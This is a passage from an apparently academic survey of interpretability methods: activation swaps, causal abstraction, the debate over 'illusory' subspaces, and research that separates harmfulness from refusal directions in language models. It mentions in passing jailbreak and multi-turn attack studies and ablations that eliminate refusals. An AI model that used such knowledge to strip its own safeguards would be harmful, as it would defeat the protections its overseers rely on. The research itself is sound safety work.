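The component along $v$ becomes $v^{\top}x_s$, and everything perpendicular to $v$ stays as it was. For a subspace with an orthonormal basis $V$, the swap is $x_b + VV^{\top}(x_s - x_b)$. Two perpendicular directions can also take their values from two different sources, $s$ and $t$:

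$$x_b' = x_b + (u^{\top}x_s - u^{\top}x_b)\,u + (v^{\top}x_t - v^{\top}x_b)\,v$$

### Natural values in unnatural combinations

Suppose the component along a refusal direction is about 8 on harmless prompts and 12 on harmful ones. Ablation sets it to 0, which is outside its normal range, and strong steering might raise it to 40. A swap keeps it within that range by setting it to about 8 or 12. A swap also has no strength setting that a researcher could adjust until an effect appears.

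The value is natural, but its combination with the rest of the activation may not be. Take a base activation $(1, 0)$, a source activation $(-1, 0)$ and the direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The formula gives

$$(1,0) - \sqrt{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1,1) = (0,-1)$$

The mixture lies entirely along the second axis, although neither input has any component along it. If a later layer depends on that axis, the swap can change the output through a connection that neither input activates.

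### What one mechanism and two mechanisms predict

To interpret a swap, a researcher needs a prediction of what it should do. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out the theory behind such predictions. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm with named variables and matches each variable to a part of the network. If the algorithm describes the network correctly, swapping a variable in the algorithm gives the same output as swapping the matching part of the network. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps on which the two outputs agree.

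For example, suppose that in the base input, a user claims that 18 − 12 is 5, and the model's earlier reply contained no praise. The model disputes the claim and doesn't praise the user. One source input differs from the base only in that the claim is correct, and the other differs only in that the earlier reply praised the user. The candidate directions are $u$ for correctness and $v$ for praise.

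If the model has two mechanisms, its agreement depends only on the component along $u$, and its praise only on the component along $v$. If it has one shared mechanism, a correct claim or earlier praise raises a single approval signal, which the network writes along both directions. Raising either component then makes the model both agree and praise. The last two columns show invented results for 20 base inputs per swap.

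| Swap into the base | Two mechanisms predict | One shared mechanism predicts | Results that fit two | Results that fit one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ from the correct-claim source | agrees, no praise | agrees and praises | 17 | 2 |
| $v$ from the praise source | disputes, praises | agrees and praises | 16 | 3 |
| both of these | agrees and praises | agrees and praises | 18 | 18 |
| $u$ from the praise source | disputes, no praise | agrees and praises | 19 | 0 |
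| $v$ from the correct-claim source | disputes, no praise | agrees and praises | 20 | 0 |

The two-mechanism algorithm matches 90 of 100 results, and the shared one matches 23. The double swap can't distinguish them because both predict the same output. Taking $u$ from the praise source is more informative because a direction that carries only correctness has the same value there as in the base.

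In a network with one approval signal, the source inputs would produce both behaviours even without a swap. The swaps show whether the effect passes through $u$ and $v$ at this layer.

Accuracy is also hard to interpret without a baseline. If neither direction had any effect, the model would dispute the claim without praise every time, and the two-mechanism algorithm would still match all 40 results in the last two rows. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) measured such baselines by swapping randomly chosen subspaces. They gave Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, a price range and asked whether an amount fell inside it. An algorithm that compares the amount with the middle of the range reached an accuracy of about 0.72, not far above its baseline of about 0.60. An algorithm with two separate yes-or-no variables, one for each end of the range, reached at least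 0.85, the model's own accuracy on the task, against a baseline of about 0.50.

A simpler algorithm, with a variable for the lower end only, did equally well. The two algorithms are compatible, because the simpler one checks the upper end in its final step. High accuracy therefore shows that the network has the algorithm's variables but doesn't rule out others, so accuracy alone isn't enough to count mechanisms.

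### Sources in which both concepts change

The test requires sources that differ from the base in only one concept. Suppose separate mechanisms read correctness along the first axis and praise along the second, each with the value 0 or 1, but correct claims and praise always occur together in the conversations. The only activations are then $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The difference-in-means directions for correctness and praise are both $(1,1)$, so swapping along this vector changes both behaviours. The researcher would wrongly infer a single mechanism from this false dependence. With the base at $(0,0)$ and sources at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, subtracting the base from each source recovers the two axes.

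Even when we know the right axes in advance, the result of a swap can be ambiguous. If swapping the correctness axis changes praise, that axis might carry information about praise, or the praise mechanism might respond to correctness. When the source input differs from the original input in both concepts, we can't tell from the swap which explanation is correct.

Eftekharizadeh (2026) met this problem in *What Would Falsify It?*, a study of whether models reuse the cause of an answer when they explain it. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence in which an expert endorsed a wrong option. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, although the explanations rarely mentioned the cue. Eftekharizadeh then kept the chosen answer fixed and compared a cue that named it with a cue that named another wrong option. This changes both which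 option the cue names and whether the cue agrees with the chosen answer. Eftekharizadeh acknowledges that the design can't separate these two changes. Crossing both cues with both answers would separate them.

### Erasing and replacing as a pair

Eftekharizadeh's main proposal is to pair every favourable result with a control that resembles the real test as closely as possible but carries no information about the variable in question. Only the effect beyond the control's counts as evidence. To test a fitted direction by this standard, Eftekharizadeh used two interventions, neither of which has a strength to tune. One erases the component along the direction, as in ordinary ablation, and the other replaces it with its value under the other cue. Eftekharizadeh measured how far each intervention moved the model's next-word probabilities, as a share of the movement produced by actually changing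 the cue.

Each intervention is compared with two control directions. One is a random direction with the same spread as the activations. The other comes from the same fitting procedure, but with scrambled labels for which option each cue named. The real direction's effect must be distinguishable from zero, and each control's effect must be reliably less than half as large. Each control's effect must also be at most 10% as large as the effect of changing the cue.

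None of the three main models met the standard. In Llama-3.2-3B, the fitted direction captured the difference between cues with an $R^2$ of 0.95, and erasing it had a clear effect, though only 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue. Erasing the fitted direction had a larger effect than erasing the random direction, but the scrambled-label direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of the effect came from the fitting procedure or from general properties of the activations. Replacing the component in the same model had no detectable effect.

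Llama-3.2-1B, which Eftekharizadeh added later, showed the opposite pattern. Erasing had no clear effect, while replacing had an effect of about 0.05%, which met the standard. However, the swap along the real direction changed the activation about 3 times as much as the scrambled-label control did and about 12 times as much as the random one. This larger edit may explain the whole result. Directions of equal length can produce edits of different sizes because the size of a swap is $|v^{\top}x_s - v^{\top}x_b|$, and the two inputs differ a lot along a fitted direction.

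Erasing one of two refusal directions would test whether refusal depends on the activation's component along that direction, including any part that is the same on every prompt, whereas swapping the component between two inputs would test only the part that differs between them. If the component were 10 on every prompt, erasing it could have a large effect, but swapping it would have none.

### Different circuits, interchangeable states

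Swaps can also provide evidence against a supposed second mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied circuits, the subsets of a network's components and connections that suffice for a task. The task was to copy a word from an earlier sequence, so after "A B C D … A B C" the model should continue with "D". The researchers used one set of words from each of four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed set. They then used an automated method to search for a circuit for each set in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

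In the largest model, most of the difference between circuits for different bands came from the search used to find them. Circuits for two different bands shared only 37% of their combined connections, but repeated searches within one band produced circuits that shared only about 39%.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then swapped the whole activation at the position where the model predicts the next word between inputs from different bands. In the four models with at least 160 million parameters, the output followed the source input with at least 0.94 accuracy in all 20 pairings of sets. Swaps within one band were no more accurate, differing by at most 0.004. In the 70-million-parameter model, which often failed the task even without swaps, accuracy was 0.47 for both kinds of swap.

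The swap is weaker evidence for a single mechanism than it appears from these numbers. Accuracy was highest in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24, where the activation may already contain the answer. A late swap would work just as well if separate mechanisms copied rare and common words but wrote the answer in the same format. The swap therefore shows that the bands share a format in those layers, but not whether the same mechanism produced the answer in each band.

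A transfer test provides better evidence. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the connections that appeared only in one band's circuit and added them to the connections common to all bands. The added connections improved accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. To check that the method could detect two real mechanisms, they trained small networks to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from a memorised table after another. They kept the six networks in which ablation confirmed that the two rules used different components. In these networks, connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

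### A direction that the network doesn't normally use

Swapping one direction is riskier than swapping a whole activation, because it can create combinations like the $(0,-1)$ above. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* demonstrates the problem in a network with three hidden units. The network turns an input $x$ into $h = (x, 0, x)$ and outputs $y = 2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. Unit 1 varies with the input but is causally disconnected from the output. Unit 2 is dormant, meaning it could change the output but is always 0. Unit 3 carries the input's value to the output.

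Now take the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which joins the disconnected unit to the dormant one. Because unit 1 differs between inputs, a swap along $v$ changes both units, and the change in unit 2 reaches the output. For a base input of 1 and a source input of 5:

| Intervention | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | $(1, 0, 1)$ | 1 |
| Swap unit 3 | $(1, 0, 5)$ | 5 |
| Swap along $v$ | $(3, 2, 1)$ | 5 |
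| Ablate unit 3 | $(1, 0, 0)$ | 0 |
| Ablate $v$ | $(0.5, -0.5, 1)$ | 0 |
| Ablate unit 3, then swap along $v$ | $(3, 2, 0)$ | 4 |
| Swap unit 3 and $v$ | $(3, 2, 5)$ | 9 |
| Swap all three units | $(5, 0, 5)$ | 5 |

The joint swap suggests that $v$ is not a second mechanism, because swapping $v$ and unit 3 together raises the output to 9, although the source input itself produces only 5. The other results make $v$ look like a separate mechanism. It is perpendicular to unit 3, and ablating either one leaves the component along the other unchanged. Swapping $v$ controls the output as effectively as swapping unit 3 does, and ablating $v$ removes the output. $v$ still has its full effect, a rise of 4, after unit 3 is ablated, and the effects of the two swaps are exactly additive.

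The same paper reports a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, so the right answer is "Mary". The paper used distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until swapping it has the desired effect. Here, a swap between two sentences with the names in opposite order was meant to make the model rank "John" above "Mary". The paper searched for one direction inside the MLP of layer 8, which earlier work had not found to play a significant role in the task, and for another in the residual stream just after that layer. The table shows how much each swap reduced the gap between the two names' logits and how often it changed the model's answer.

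| What was swapped | Reduction of the gap | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of it that reaches the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The part of it that later attention heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Swapping the whole MLP activation made the model slightly more confident in the right name, but swapping one direction inside it closed almost half the gap. Most of this effect disappeared when the part of the direction disconnected from the MLP's output was removed. Many such directions can exist because this MLP has 3,072 hidden units but writes to only 768 dimensions, which leaves at least 2,304 dimensions disconnected. The search even found a direction with a stronger effect after the MLP's weights were replaced with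 random numbers.

The residual-stream direction, by contrast, hardly depended on a disconnected part for its effect, and it had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction the later attention heads were most sensitive to. The paper argues that the residual stream is less prone to the illusion because every update at a token position passes through it, so no earlier signal can bypass a swap made there.

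### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these effects as facts about how networks spread information over many units, and think interpretability methods should reveal them.

In their main argument, they apply the proposed check to unit 3, the direction that the three-unit network obviously uses. The check keeps only the part of a direction that the output weights read. For unit 3, this part is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and swapping along it moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect remains, so the check would classify the genuine direction as an illusion.

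This figure depends on Wu and colleagues using the remaining part at its reduced length, whereas the original check rescales it to length one. The rescaled vector is $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$, and swapping along it changes the hidden units to $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$, with an output of 5, so unit 3 passes. This contradicts their statement that rescaling would make the problem worse. However, $v$ also passes, because the part of $v$ that affects the output points along the same vector. The check therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network, so Wu and colleagues are right that it is unreliable there, though for a different reason than the one they give.

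They also point out that the network can be described as computing $x - x + x$, where the $-x$ cancels one of the two copies of the input. The original paper also concedes that rotating the three hidden units gives an equally valid description in which $v$ carries the signal. But the paper argues that real models are different, because such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the network.

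The choice of word matters little to the question of whether there is one mechanism or two. The network carries one copy of $x$ along $v$, which adds $x$ to the output, and another along $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which subtracts it. No input changes one copy without changing the other, so the successful swap along $v$ is not evidence of a second signal.

Wu and colleagues also object that the GPT-2 experiment seems to have failed to find any structure, since interchange accuracy was at most 4.2% in a model that solves 91.6% of the examples. The original paper had already argued that one component among several can matter without changing the answer on its own, which is reasonable for a task that many components share. The objection has less force against the paper's second experiment, on factual recall, where swapping a learned direction changed the model's answers but swapping the whole MLP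 had a negligible effect.

### How training inflates a direction's effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain in general how a part of an activation can have a larger effect than the whole. Let $\Delta = x_s - x_b$ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let $w$ be the gradient of the output, the direction in which the output rises fastest. To a first approximation, swapping the whole activation changes the output by $w^{\top}\Delta$, and swapping along a unit vector $d$ changes it by

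$$(w^{\top}d)(d^{\top}\Delta)$$

If perpendicular directions $d_1, d_2, \dots$ span the space, these effects add up to the effect of swapping the whole space. Swapping one direction can therefore have a larger effect than swapping the whole space only if the combined effect of swapping the others is in the opposite direction. In the three-unit network, swapping unit 3 adds 4, swapping $v$ adds 4, and swapping $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ subtracts 4, for a total of 4.

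The largest possible effect belongs to the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$. If $\theta$ is the angle between them, and it is less than 90°, this direction exceeds the whole by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

The three-unit network has $\theta \approx 72°$ and a factor of about 2.1, so swapping the best direction would push its output from 1 to about 9.3. As $\theta$ approaches 90°, the effect of swapping the whole activation shrinks to zero, but the effect of swapping the best direction doesn't. A direction can then control the output even where a whole swap does nothing, as in the GPT-2 example, where the figure is 46.7% for one direction and −8% for the whole MLP.

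Distributed alignment search usually trains a direction to make the source's answer more probable, with no penalty for exceeding the effect the network itself produces. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this excess in 14 models of up to 32 billion parameters. In the last activation before the output, where swapping the whole activation reproduces the source's output exactly, swapping only the learned direction typically had 1.6 to 3 times the effect of the whole swap. When they changed only the training objective, to match the effect of the whole swap instead of maximizing the effect, the typical error fell to 3%.

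They compared swapping a learned direction with swapping the whole activation earlier in the network, at 18,221 combinations of layer and text position in six small models. The direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At 4,300, swapping the direction changed the output although swapping the whole activation had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with another part of the sentence. These effects were mostly small, with a median of 4% of the effect of changing the input. Much of the direction's extra effect came from attention, because swapping a learned direction can make later tokens attend to a word they would otherwise mostly ignore.

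Difference-in-means directions have less of this problem, because nobody trains them to have an effect. In the same six models, they produced about 88% of the effect of a whole swap. Most refusal and sycophancy directions in this field are difference-in-means directions, but Wollschläger and colleagues trained their representationally independent directions to change refusal. It is not known whether the effects of those trained directions are inflated, because Tanyel and Ayvaz studied swaps in models without chat training, and their numbers don't carry over to ablation or steering.

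### What to compare a swap with

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of swapping any learned direction alongside the effect of swapping the whole activation at the same place. The whole activation should be swapped either alone or together with one other part of the sentence, whichever has the larger effect. If the direction has a larger effect than the whole swap, they attribute the excess to the training objective. If the direction has an effect and the whole swap has none, they advise against concluding that the network uses that place. Repeating the swap with attention frozen at its ordinary values shows how much of the effect travels through attention. In a film review given to Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction at the word "cherished" had 8.5 times the effect of the whole swap, and freezing attention removed 89% of the direction's effect.

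This comparison measures only the size of the effect. Swapping the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 also has a larger effect than swapping the whole activation (140.7% against 123.6%), yet there is good independent evidence that the model uses something close to that direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* identifies which components write to the direction and which read it. Equivalent evidence for a claimed second refusal mechanism would be an earlier component that writes the new direction on some harmful prompts and a later one that responds to it.

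Swapping the whole activation can also hide real mechanisms if they oppose each other. Suppose the source request is more dangerous than the base request, which raises the log-odds of refusal by 2, but also comes from a verified professional, which lowers them by 2. Swapping the whole activation then has no effect, even though swapping either direction alone has a large, genuine one. Using a source that differs from the base in only one concept avoids this problem. If the source differs only in danger, swapping the whole activation raises the log-odds by 2, so if swapping the danger direction alone raises them by 5, that effect is clearly inflated.

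## Separating harmfulness from refusal when both produce refusals

Studies of refusal usually measure how often the model refuses, but that rate can't distinguish a direction for harmfulness from a direction for refusal. A model will refuse to give a cake recipe if an intervention makes it represent the request as harmful, and also if the intervention triggers its refusal mechanism directly. Arditi and colleagues left open which of the two their direction represented.

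A task on which the two hypotheses predict different answers can separate them. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) builds one by asking models whether a request could cause harm, instead of asking them to carry it out.

### Two token positions and four groups of requests

A chat model's prompt ends with a few fixed template tokens, which the software adds after the user's request to mark the end of the user's turn. Zhao and colleagues noticed that models refused harmful requests much less often when these tokens were missing, which suggested that refusal develops at those positions. They therefore recorded activations at the last token of the request and the last token of the whole prompt.

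They sorted requests into four groups, by whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused it. Refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones served as reference clusters. Zhao and colleagues then checked which cluster the model's mistakes were closer to:

| Mistake | Closer cluster at the end of the request | Closer cluster at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted harmful request | refused harmful | accepted harmless |
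| Refused harmless request | accepted harmless | refused harmful |

Activations at the end of the request clustered by harmfulness, while those at the end of the prompt clustered by the model's behaviour. Zhao and colleagues also tried neighbouring tokens, but only the last token of the request showed the harmfulness pattern in every model.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledged another explanation for the second column. The activations at the end of the prompt might also represent harmfulness, and the model might accept a harmful request because they wrongly represent it as harmless. The clustering results can't rule this out, so they turned to steering.

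The harmfulness direction is the difference in means between harmful and harmless requests at the last token of the request. The refusal direction is the same kind of difference at the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, their cosine similarity was only about 0.1. Adding either direction made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 refuse harmless requests.

### The reply inversion task

Zhao and colleagues put each request into a sentence such as "User wants to make a cake" and then asked the model, "Could this user prompt cause harm? Answer 'Certainly' if it could, otherwise 'No'." They called this the reply inversion task because a model normally replies negatively to harmful requests and positively to harmless ones, whereas here the correct answer for a harmful request is "Certainly".

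If the two directions represent what their names suggest, steering should have these effects:

| Intervention | Harmless request, asked normally | Harmless request, asked about harm | Harmful request, asked about harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | complies | "No" | "Certainly" |
| Add harmfulness | refuses | "Certainly" | "Certainly" |
| Add refusal | refuses | "No" | "No" |
| Subtract harmfulness | complies | "No" | "No" |

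On harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". Zhao and colleagues concluded that the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgement of the request and the refusal direction mainly triggers refusal.

The evidence about the harmfulness direction is fairly strong because it combines two tasks. A vector that only promoted the word "Certainly" could explain the changed verdicts but not the refusals of ordinary requests, while one that only promoted refusal words could explain the refusals but not the verdicts. A change in how the model judges the request explains both results.

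### What does "No" mean?

The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker. The model also answers "No" to harmless requests without steering, so a vector with no effect would produce the same result. Harmful requests are more informative because there the refusal direction should change "Certainly" to "No", which neither such a vector nor a second harmfulness direction would do. Zhao and colleagues' conference slides give the example of a request about making a bomb, where either subtracting harmfulness or adding refusal changes the answer to "No".

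A reader on the forum LessWrong raised a different objection. The plotted "refusal rate" was the share of "No" answers, but a model that says "No" has answered the question, not declined to answer it. The reader argued that the refusal direction had therefore failed to cause a refusal, which might undermine the claim that it mediates refusal.

Zhao and colleagues confirmed that they had counted "No" answers and explained that the prompt makes the model choose between two words. They said the name "refusal direction" describes what the direction does. Adding it makes the model produce words that express refusal, and the context determines which words. They said that without the forced choice, a steered model may ignore the question and decline, or may still answer something like "No".

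This reply keeps the two directions distinct but narrows what the second one represents. The experiment separates judging a request harmful from producing negative words. It doesn't show that the model makes a separate decision to decline, and Zhao and colleagues agreed that this question deserves more study.

Asking for neutral answers would help, such as "A" when the request could cause harm and "B" otherwise. A harmfulness direction should still change the answer. A direction that promotes negative words should have little effect on the choice between two letters, and a model that refuses should give neither letter.

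The scoring can also guard against a general tendency to say "no". *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) averages the rate of "yes" on harmful requests and the rate of "no" on harmless ones, so a model that always says "no" scores 0.5. After the researchers removed some of the models' weights, some models refused even when asked only whether a request was harmful. To test whether such a model could still judge harm, the researchers started its answer with a neutral phrase that led up to a verdict.

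### Effects of the token position

Zhao and colleagues' two directions are supposed to represent different things, but they also come from different token positions, which is a concern given the results of *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026). That paper computed a harm direction at the last token of the request in 75 training runs. In 71 of them, the identity of that token explained how strongly prompts pointed along the direction. If harmful examples mostly ended in a full stop and harmless ones in a question mark, for example, the mean difference would partly be a punctuation direction. The paper therefore stopped using the harm direction as a comparison for the refusal direction.

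Removing the average effect of each final token still left a signal. In a subset of the training recipes, pairs of models trained the same way had a correlation of 0.74 on the harm direction, about the same as on the refusal direction (0.73 to 0.80). Punctuation also can't easily explain why steering makes a model classify a cake recipe as harmful, so the reply inversion result is less exposed to this problem than the clusters are.

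The position where a steering vector is added can also change its effect. A vector computed at the end of the prompt may do nothing when added to the words of the request, because later layers don't use it there. To rule out this explanation, a researcher would add each direction at each position and compare all four results.

### Directions that change judgement and refusal differently

In a later experiment, described in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used matched wording and reported numbers for both outcomes. They wrote 100 pairs of requests for each of 11 risk categories. In one pair, one request asked for a fake invoice scheme and the other asked for a clean invoice process. The researchers computed a harm direction for each category at the last token of the request, then removed its component along a general harm direction.

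They steered Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B along the remaining vectors on up to 100 harmless requests. For each vector, they measured how many more requests the model judged harmful in the reply inversion task and how many it refused when asked normally. Vectors that raised one number usually raised the other, with rank correlations across categories of 0.94 in Gemma, 0.81 in Llama and 0.82 in Qwen. But two of the vectors in Qwen had opposite strengths:

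| Vector in Qwen | Rise in "harmful" judgements | Refusals caused |
|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 60.6 points | 1.0% |
| Illegal activity | 5.1 points | 7.1% |

A single signal could explain the first row alone. The threshold for judging that a request *could* cause harm is lower than the threshold for refusing it, so a moderate push might change the judgement without causing a refusal. The two rows together are harder to explain this way. If one signal controlled both outcomes, the vector that caused more "harmful" judgements should have caused at least as many refusals as the other vector.

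That second comparison rests on very few refusals. The percentages are consistent with 1 refusal against 7 in a sample of 99 requests. A paired test would give a p-value of 0.03 if both vectors triggered the same refusal and 0.07 if they didn't, and this pair is one of 55 possible pairs in Qwen. The interventions also differed slightly, because Park, Jeong and colleagues steered only the request when measuring judgement but also steered the template tokens when measuring refusal. Their results do show that a vector can change a model's judgement a great deal with almost no effect on refusal, but the evidence for the opposite case is weak.

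### One-way dependence and causal order

Harmfulness and refusal can be different representations without being independent. The natural hypothesis is that the harmfulness representation causes the refusal representation. If so, ablating harmfulness should weaken the expression of refusal, while ablating refusal should leave the expression of harmfulness unchanged.

A chain therefore fails the criterion of representational independence, but a researcher who reported only that the two directions are "dependent" would miss the most useful finding, which is the direction of the dependence. The two halves of the criterion are more informative when reported separately:

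| Arrangement | Expression of refusal after ablating harmfulness | Expression of harmfulness after ablating refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness feeds refusal | falls | unchanged |
| Refusal feeds harmfulness | unchanged | falls |
| Each feeds the other | falls | falls |
| The request feeds each separately | unchanged | unchanged |

The expression of refusal may not fall to zero in the first row, because a model can also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm, such as being unable to answer a question.

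The architecture can make a dependence look one-way when it isn't. These language models compute a token's activations from only that token and the ones before it, so nothing at the end of the prompt can affect the last token of the request. If a researcher ablates refusal only at the end of the prompt and measures harmfulness at the end of the request, harmfulness will stay unchanged whether or not it depends on refusal. Likewise, an ablation at layer 20 can't change activations at layer 10. A test of whether harmfulness depends on refusal has to ablate the refusal direction at every layer and token, then measure harmfulness in later layers and at later tokens too.

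The model's behaviour provides a second check. If harmfulness feeds refusal, ablating the refusal direction should stop refusals while the model still judges harmful requests to be harmful. Ablating the harmfulness direction should reduce both refusals and judgements of harm. Combining ablation with addition tests the order more directly. Adding the refusal direction should still make the model refuse requests it judges harmless, even when the harmfulness direction is ablated. Adding the harmfulness direction while refusal is ablated at every layer should change the model's judgement but no longer cause refusals. If it still does, harmfulness must also affect refusal by a route that bypasses the refusal direction.

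Reblitz-Richardson tested part of this order in OLMo-3, using 42 pairs of closely matched requests and a small subspace built from examples of moral and neutral text. Reblitz-Richardson swapped larger and larger parts of this subspace between the two requests in a pair. The effect on moral judgement grew with the size of the swapped part, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about the effect of a single harm direction. This supports the step from harmfulness to refusal, although about three-quarters of the causal input to refusal lay outside the moral subspace.

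The other evidence is an ablation in the same model that eliminated refusals but hardly changed moral judgement. Together, the two results fit a chain in which judging a request harmful leads to refusal. But moral judgement isn't the same as judging whether a request could cause harm, so this still needs to be tested by ablating refusal and then asking the model about harm. The order may also differ between models. In Llama 3.1, refusal responded to broad moral content, and in Qwen2.5 the sample was too small to settle the question.

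A category-specific harm signal and a general one may be successive steps towards the same refusal. When Park, Jeong and colleagues added one of their category vectors at a single layer, activations in later layers usually pointed more strongly along the general harm direction, even though the two directions were perpendicular at that layer. Random perpendicular vectors had a smaller effect. The angle between two directions at one layer therefore wouldn't reveal such a link.

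### Three directions in a reasoning model

A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers may also refuse because of that reasoning, which can reach a different conclusion from the model's initial impression of the request. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* (2026) examined this in GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. Besides steering, the paper replaced the model's reasoning with text that reached a different conclusion. This makes it possible to vary the request and the reasoning separately.

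The study found three separable directions, with different effects:

| Direction | What it appears to represent | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | harmfulness before any reasoning | smooth changes, but general ability declines at high strength |
| Mismatch | whether the reasoning fits the prompt | changes how far the model trusts its own reasoning |
| Refusal | refusal | endless deliberation instead of a clean change in behaviour |

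Steering one way along the mismatch direction made the model comply abruptly, while steering the other way produced self-doubt and loops of repeated reasoning. The study interprets refusal in this model as an interaction between an intuitive harm signal, the written reasoning, and a mechanism that determines whether the reasoning overrides the intuition.

The refusal direction separated the examples best, but here too a good readout was a poor means of control. The three vectors have different effects, so they aren't interchangeable, but this doesn't establish that they act through three different mechanisms. A vector that makes the model deliberate endlessly, for example, may be disrupting reasoning in general. The study's account would be supported if ablating the mismatch direction reduced the influence of the reasoning on the final answer but left the expression of the initial harm signal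 intact.

### Harmfulness and refusal during the response

The two signals can also change while a model is writing. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for harmfulness and refusal from activations averaged over the first 32 tokens of the response. They obtained the refusal direction by comparing refusals with harmful responses to the same kind of prompt, so the prompt's harmfulness couldn't account for the difference. The harmfulness direction came from comparing harmful responses with harmless ones.

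In Llama 3.1 8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions from the prompt and the response all lay close to a single axis at layer 12. By layer 27, the two harmfulness directions still resembled each other, as did the two refusal directions, but harmfulness and refusal were nearly perpendicular. A test at a single layer would therefore have suggested one representation at layer 12 but two at layer 27. The directions had the same general structure in five model families.

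The cosine between the two response directions needs a correction, however, because both use the average for harmful responses, with opposite signs. If the averages for refusals, harmful responses and harmless responses are perpendicular vectors of length one, written $r$, $h$ and $b$, then

$$\cos(r-h,\,h-b) = \frac{-h^{\top}h}{\sqrt{2}\cdot\sqrt{2}} = -\frac{1}{2}$$

Three unrelated averages would give a cosine of −0.5, so a cosine near zero doesn't by itself show that the representations are unrelated. Using separate sets of harmful responses for the two directions wouldn't fix this, because both sets would have nearly the same average.

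Chua and colleagues also looked at disguised harmful requests that the model complied with. One kind of disguise left harmfulness strongly expressed at the prompt but suppressed refusal, which fits the view that harmfulness normally leads to refusal and the disguise blocked that step. Another suppressed harmfulness and left refusal strongly expressed, yet the model still complied. This second result counts somewhat against the idea that the refusal direction measures a decision to refuse, and suggests that strong expression of the direction doesn't produce a refusal without the right context. In both cases, harmfulness and refusal were strongly expressed once the model had begun to write the harmful response, but it kept writing.

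Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content while producing it. The activations might instead reflect the harmful words already written, whether or not later computation uses that information to decide about refusal. Steering shows that a harm signal can affect refusal at this stage. When *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) added a harm direction to the response tokens of a small Qwen model, refusals of harmful requests rose, but so did refusals of harmless ones. A harmfulness direction should raise both, since it was added regardless of the request.

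Chua and colleagues then trained models to express both directions whenever a request was harmful. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average success rate of attacks fell from 43% to 9%, and refusals on a test of harmless requests fell from 11% to 4%. Ordinary training on the same examples reduced the attack success rate to 16% but raised refusals of harmless requests to 24%. Their method also penalised changes to the model's output on harmless requests, which the ordinary training did not, so the improvement can't be attributed to coupling the directions alone.

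The two prompt positions differ similarly in multi-turn conversations. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found that directions from the end of the request usually detected harm better than directions from the end of the prompt. The paper also computed directions that separate successful attacks from failed ones. These directions, which may partly reflect refusal, had low cosine similarity with the harmfulness directions and varied more between models and kinds of attack. The paper therefore describes harmfulness and refusal as "partially distinct". These results compare readouts without intervening on the model, so they don't show what the model uses.

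Diffusion language models start with blank response positions and fill them in over several steps, so researchers can examine the activations at those positions before any response text can influence them. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) trained a classifier on these early activations and grouped its scores by whether the request was harmful and whether the model went on to refuse. The scores varied more with harmfulness than with refusal. But a tenth of the harmless requests that the model refused scored above 0.917, so the classifier probably also picked up some information about refusal.

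## Many refusal directions with one common effect

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm, such as when a request leaves out necessary information, asks for something the model can't do, or treats the model as a person. Joad and colleagues built a difference-in-means direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance. Steering along any of these directions had nearly the same effect on the refusal rate, but ablating them gave very different results.

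### Eleven directions and one trade-off

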